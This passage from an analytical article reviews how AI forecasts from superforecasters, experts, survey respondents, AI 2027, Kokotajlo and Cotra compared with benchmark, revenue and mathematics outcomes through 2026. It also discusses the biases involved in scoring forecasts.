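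Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little new ability, because of an odd mix of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates each problem's difficulty. He gave ratings of 25 or less to the five problems that the models solved and 50 to the sixth, a level he calls "brutal". Only one other IMO since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or less. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest. Christiano had allowed for this kind of luck, since an AI had four contests to try and one might suit it. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 IMO, so a harder set of problems in 2025 would probably have delayed gold by a year at most.

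### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

The Olympiad question was one of 172 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
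|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology, so their low AI forecasts did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much.

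Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's members could beat a simple program that extended the current trend, and even the median of everyone's forecasts did not clearly beat it. This is limited evidence for using trend lines to forecast AI, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks, so these scores are little help in deciding whose warnings about AI to believe.

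### The survey of forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to make predictions about AI in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They were unusually bullish, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

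| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

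RE-Bench is scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so later respondents could base their forecasts on a score of 24% instead of 2%. Cotra, who finished third, answered about a week before the announcement. FrontierMath was the main benchmark on which Cotra's forecast was not too high.

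Cybench was the worst miss, at 20 percentage points. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely causes. Some wrote about how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also based their forecasts partly on what companies would publish, and expected them to withhold high scores because a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. But Anthropic published the top result, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tried.

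The respondents had sensible reasons for their SWE-bench Verified forecasts, which turned out too high. The tasks suited reasoning models, companies were working hard on the benchmark, and scores usually rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores did not rise further, since the many models it had run had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks were more mixed. OpenAI raised its rating of biological and similar risks from medium to high, an outcome to which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. Many had argued that a model could not invent a truly new threat. They gave less thought to whether a model could meet the definition of high risk by helping someone with basic training make a known kind of weapon. Respondents also overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2%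 of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The largest error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year by December 2025, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19 billion, so the old figure explains only a small part of the error. Most of the error arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold during the year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

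People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts of the next year's benchmark scores than the others did, but were no more accurate.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, was more aggressive than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the time each change took with the time they had allowed for it. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

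| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon forecast has two scores because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was on schedule against the curve the forecasters had intended, but well behind the one in the original graph.

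The uplift forecast also scored badly. When the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its experiment in which AI slowed programmers down, and the group overestimated how much AI was already helping. By late 2025, it thought uplift had only reached the level it had assumed for the start of the year. In replies to readers, the group said the grade was arguably too harsh, because uplift had grown a good deal from its actual, lower starting point.

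Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Revenue then moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", covered five years instead of two. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He reviewed what had happened since then in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had predicted the move from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write "notes to self" before answering, and then to groups of agents that check each other's work. He had also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant.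 He made these predictions by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be, and thinks he was lucky with the exact years.

He most clearly overestimated propaganda, expecting AI to flood politics with it and split the internet into separate systems for different ideological groups. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, easing the chip shortage by 2024. He thought developers would make agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He says he should have roughly calculated the business case, because processing video games is expensive and brings in little money.

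Other things happened sooner or on a larger scale than he predicted. US restrictions on selling chips to China came in 2022 instead of 2024, and a good Diplomacy-playing AI appeared in 2022 instead of 2025. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, and he estimates that billions do.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January, Cotra published median forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. By early December, AI had passed at least two of the three forecasts below.

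| Measure | January forecast (20th to 80th percentile) | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 24 hours (15 to about 40) | About a working week |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 174 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion ($60 billion to $300 billion) | $100 billion in July, without xAI |

The time-horizon forecast looked too low within weeks, because Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Each of those tasks would take a person more than eight hours. In March, Planned Obsolescence (2026) raised the forecast for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

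Cotra also thought the measure might stop working. Several people can usefully split up a month-long software project, though not the debugging of one failed test. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Its time horizon would then shoot up without a matching gain in skill. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a project well is itself a long task.

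The January post included ten tasks in five areas. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI could do each of the easier ones by the end of the year, and 20% for each of the harder ones. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them, with two AI models doing much of the checking.

| Area | Easier task | August | Harder task | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
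| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Possible by December |
| Making games | Make a crude two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a text adventure as good as the best | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

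The last result is ambiguous because AI had proved publishable theorems but might not have been able to write them up well enough. Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. At that pace, a milestone forecast to take a year would take eight or nine months.

The probabilities held up well. They implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had done about three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast, though not by a large margin, and nearly all the surprise was in mathematics.

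### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics was the hardest area to forecast, and predictions for the FrontierMath benchmark varied widely. In August 2025, Todd forecast a top score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the top score had already reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the ECI implied a FrontierMath score of about 85%, which Cotra lowered to 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark. The actual score was 94% by September. In log-odds, Todd's forecast was too low by 3.5 and Cotra's by 1.4. Both forecasts may have been too low partly because Epoch AI corrected faulty problems, which raised the highest possible score.

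Cotra had five more months of evidence, but also extended the faster trend instead of hedging as Todd had.

FrontierMath problems have known answers, but in 2026 AI reportedly solved open problems too. In August, Cotra counted more than a dozen that AI had settled with computer-checked proofs. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. People had solved only one of the seven since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes in 2000. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

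Several people had made dated predictions about problems of this kind. Those in the table come from Todd and from *Wave 2* (2025), a report by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 published AI researchers | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium one in about 2054 (median) |
| January 2025 | Google DeepMind's chief executive | The company is close to solving one, within 12 to 18 months |
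| June 2025 | President of the Clay Institute | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about them |
| August to September 2025 | 277 LEAP experts | AI solves one or substantially helps: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

Todd himself had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advances, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

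DeepMind's estimate was the most accurate in the table. The problem DeepMind had in mind turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which a different company solved about two months after the estimated 18 months had passed. LEAP panellists who gave high probabilities often cited this estimate as strong evidence, while those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored it or distrusted company statements.

Many of the low forecasts relied on a base rate of one solution in 25 years, which implies a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027 and a 19% chance by the end of 2030. The experts' median forecasts were 10% and 20%, so as a group they allowed for almost no speedup in mathematics from AI before 2030. The base rate was a poor guide to what would happen once AI could work on the problems, because it came from a period when only people were working on them.

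The panellists also disagreed about what progress on easier problems showed. Some pointed to the Olympiad medals and FrontierMath. Others replied that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a career. They thought AI would need new concepts, and perhaps a new architecture, to solve a Millennium problem. Todd made a similar mistake. He expected too large a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

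Some panellists gave low forecasts because they thought the question depended on when the prize was awarded, not on when the mathematical problem was solved. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so these panellists considered 2027 nearly impossible. They could be right about the award without having foreseen that AI would solve the problem in 2026.

### Scores by group

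In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon show how cautious the other groups were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

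At METR's doubling times from January, of 89 or 131 days, a time horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to between 6 and 11 hours by the end of December. All three groups were therefore predicting a sharp slowdown. Todd had predicted 6 hours, the bottom of that range, and in October thought this was on track.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, were also too low. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above average, but the best score had reached 53% a year before that deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion may be too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by then.

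Company leaders look much worse in a different set of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five settled by September, only the Olympiad gold had come true. Three of the four misses were predictions by Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, all with 2025 deadlines. This verdict is partly compatible with Todd's, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. But a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was far from right.

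### What the errors have in common

Many of the low forecasts began from the wrong trend or did not use one. Respondents to the 2025 survey judged Cybench by how hard it looked, and LEAP's panel expected growth in time horizons to slow, although there was no sign of a slowdown in the data. Todd averaged an old trend with a new one. These mistakes are easier to correct than a general lack of imagination, because a forecaster can check for each one before giving a number.

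The direction of the error also depended on the subject. Forecasters mostly underestimated revenue and performance on tasks that a computer can check. They more often overestimated outcomes that depended on building things, institutions or public opinion, such as chip factories, propaganda and concern about technology. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, because a computer checks the answers but the survey respondents' forecasts and the scenario's forecast were both too high.

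The misses are also fewer than they seem. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all rise when models get better in general, so a forecaster who underestimates general progress will guess too low on all three because of a single mistake.

### Does hindsight choose the questions?

Questions chosen in advance are a fairer test of forecasters than the bad misses people remember. A history built from Minerva, the Olympiad and Navier–Stokes will always show forecasters expecting too little, and a list of loud predictions by company leaders will show the opposite. On the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, the median forecast was clearly too low on two, too high on one and almost exact on two.

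Choosing questions in advance does not remove every bias. Cotra picked tasks that were easy to specify and noted that AI tends to be better at these. People also rarely write questions about abilities that seem completely out of reach, so a set of questions can miss the largest surprises and the areas where AI makes no progress.

Scoring early creates another bias. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten benchmark scores for the end of December, five of them too low and five too high. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so by October some of the low forecasts will already have failed, but none of the high ones can fail until the year is over. A reviewer in October could find three forecasts that were too low and none that were too high, even though the errors were balanced. Todd's review in October and Cotra's in August both have this problem, although this bias can't explain a miss as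 large as a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%.

The 2022 tournament has a version of the same problem. A question that asks what year something will happen can be settled early only if the event happens early. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, and those answers could look different.

### Correcting for past underestimates

The 2025 survey shows how little a forecaster who has been too low several times can improve by simply raising every forecast. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the actual gain in log-odds from the post-o3 scores averaged 1.2 times the median forecast. The table shows the effect of making every expected gain 20% larger.

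| Benchmark | Median forecast | Corrected forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 67% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 67% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 44% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 90% | 80.9% |

The correction improves the first two forecasts but worsens the last two. It reduces the total error by only about a fifth, even though its size was fitted to the actual outcomes. A forecaster choosing the size in advance would probably do worse.

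Forecasters also need different corrections, since superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress while the *AI 2027* group overestimated it on most of its measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved the dates to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, a change in the causes of progress that stretching a timetable by a fixed amount does not account for.

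Correcting a specific mistake has worked better than raising a forecast just because the last one was too low. Steinhardt's predictions for 2023, made after Minerva's result, were close on both benchmarks. Todd says his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, once he had adopted the faster trend and stopped treating a doubling from a low score as a small gain.

The January post gave a 10% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. In August, Cotra did not think faster progress on the ten tasks was enough reason to automatically raise the probabilities of more extreme events like this. Solving Olympiad problems early is weak evidence about whether AI can choose research directions without people.

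Cotra's March revision to the time-horizon forecast may turn out to be an overcorrection. If GPT-6 Astra's September time horizon of a working week means 40 hours, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 80 hours by the end of December. That is far above the January forecast of 24 hours but below the revised forecast of more than 100. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, and a stronger model could still push the figure past 100 hours by then.
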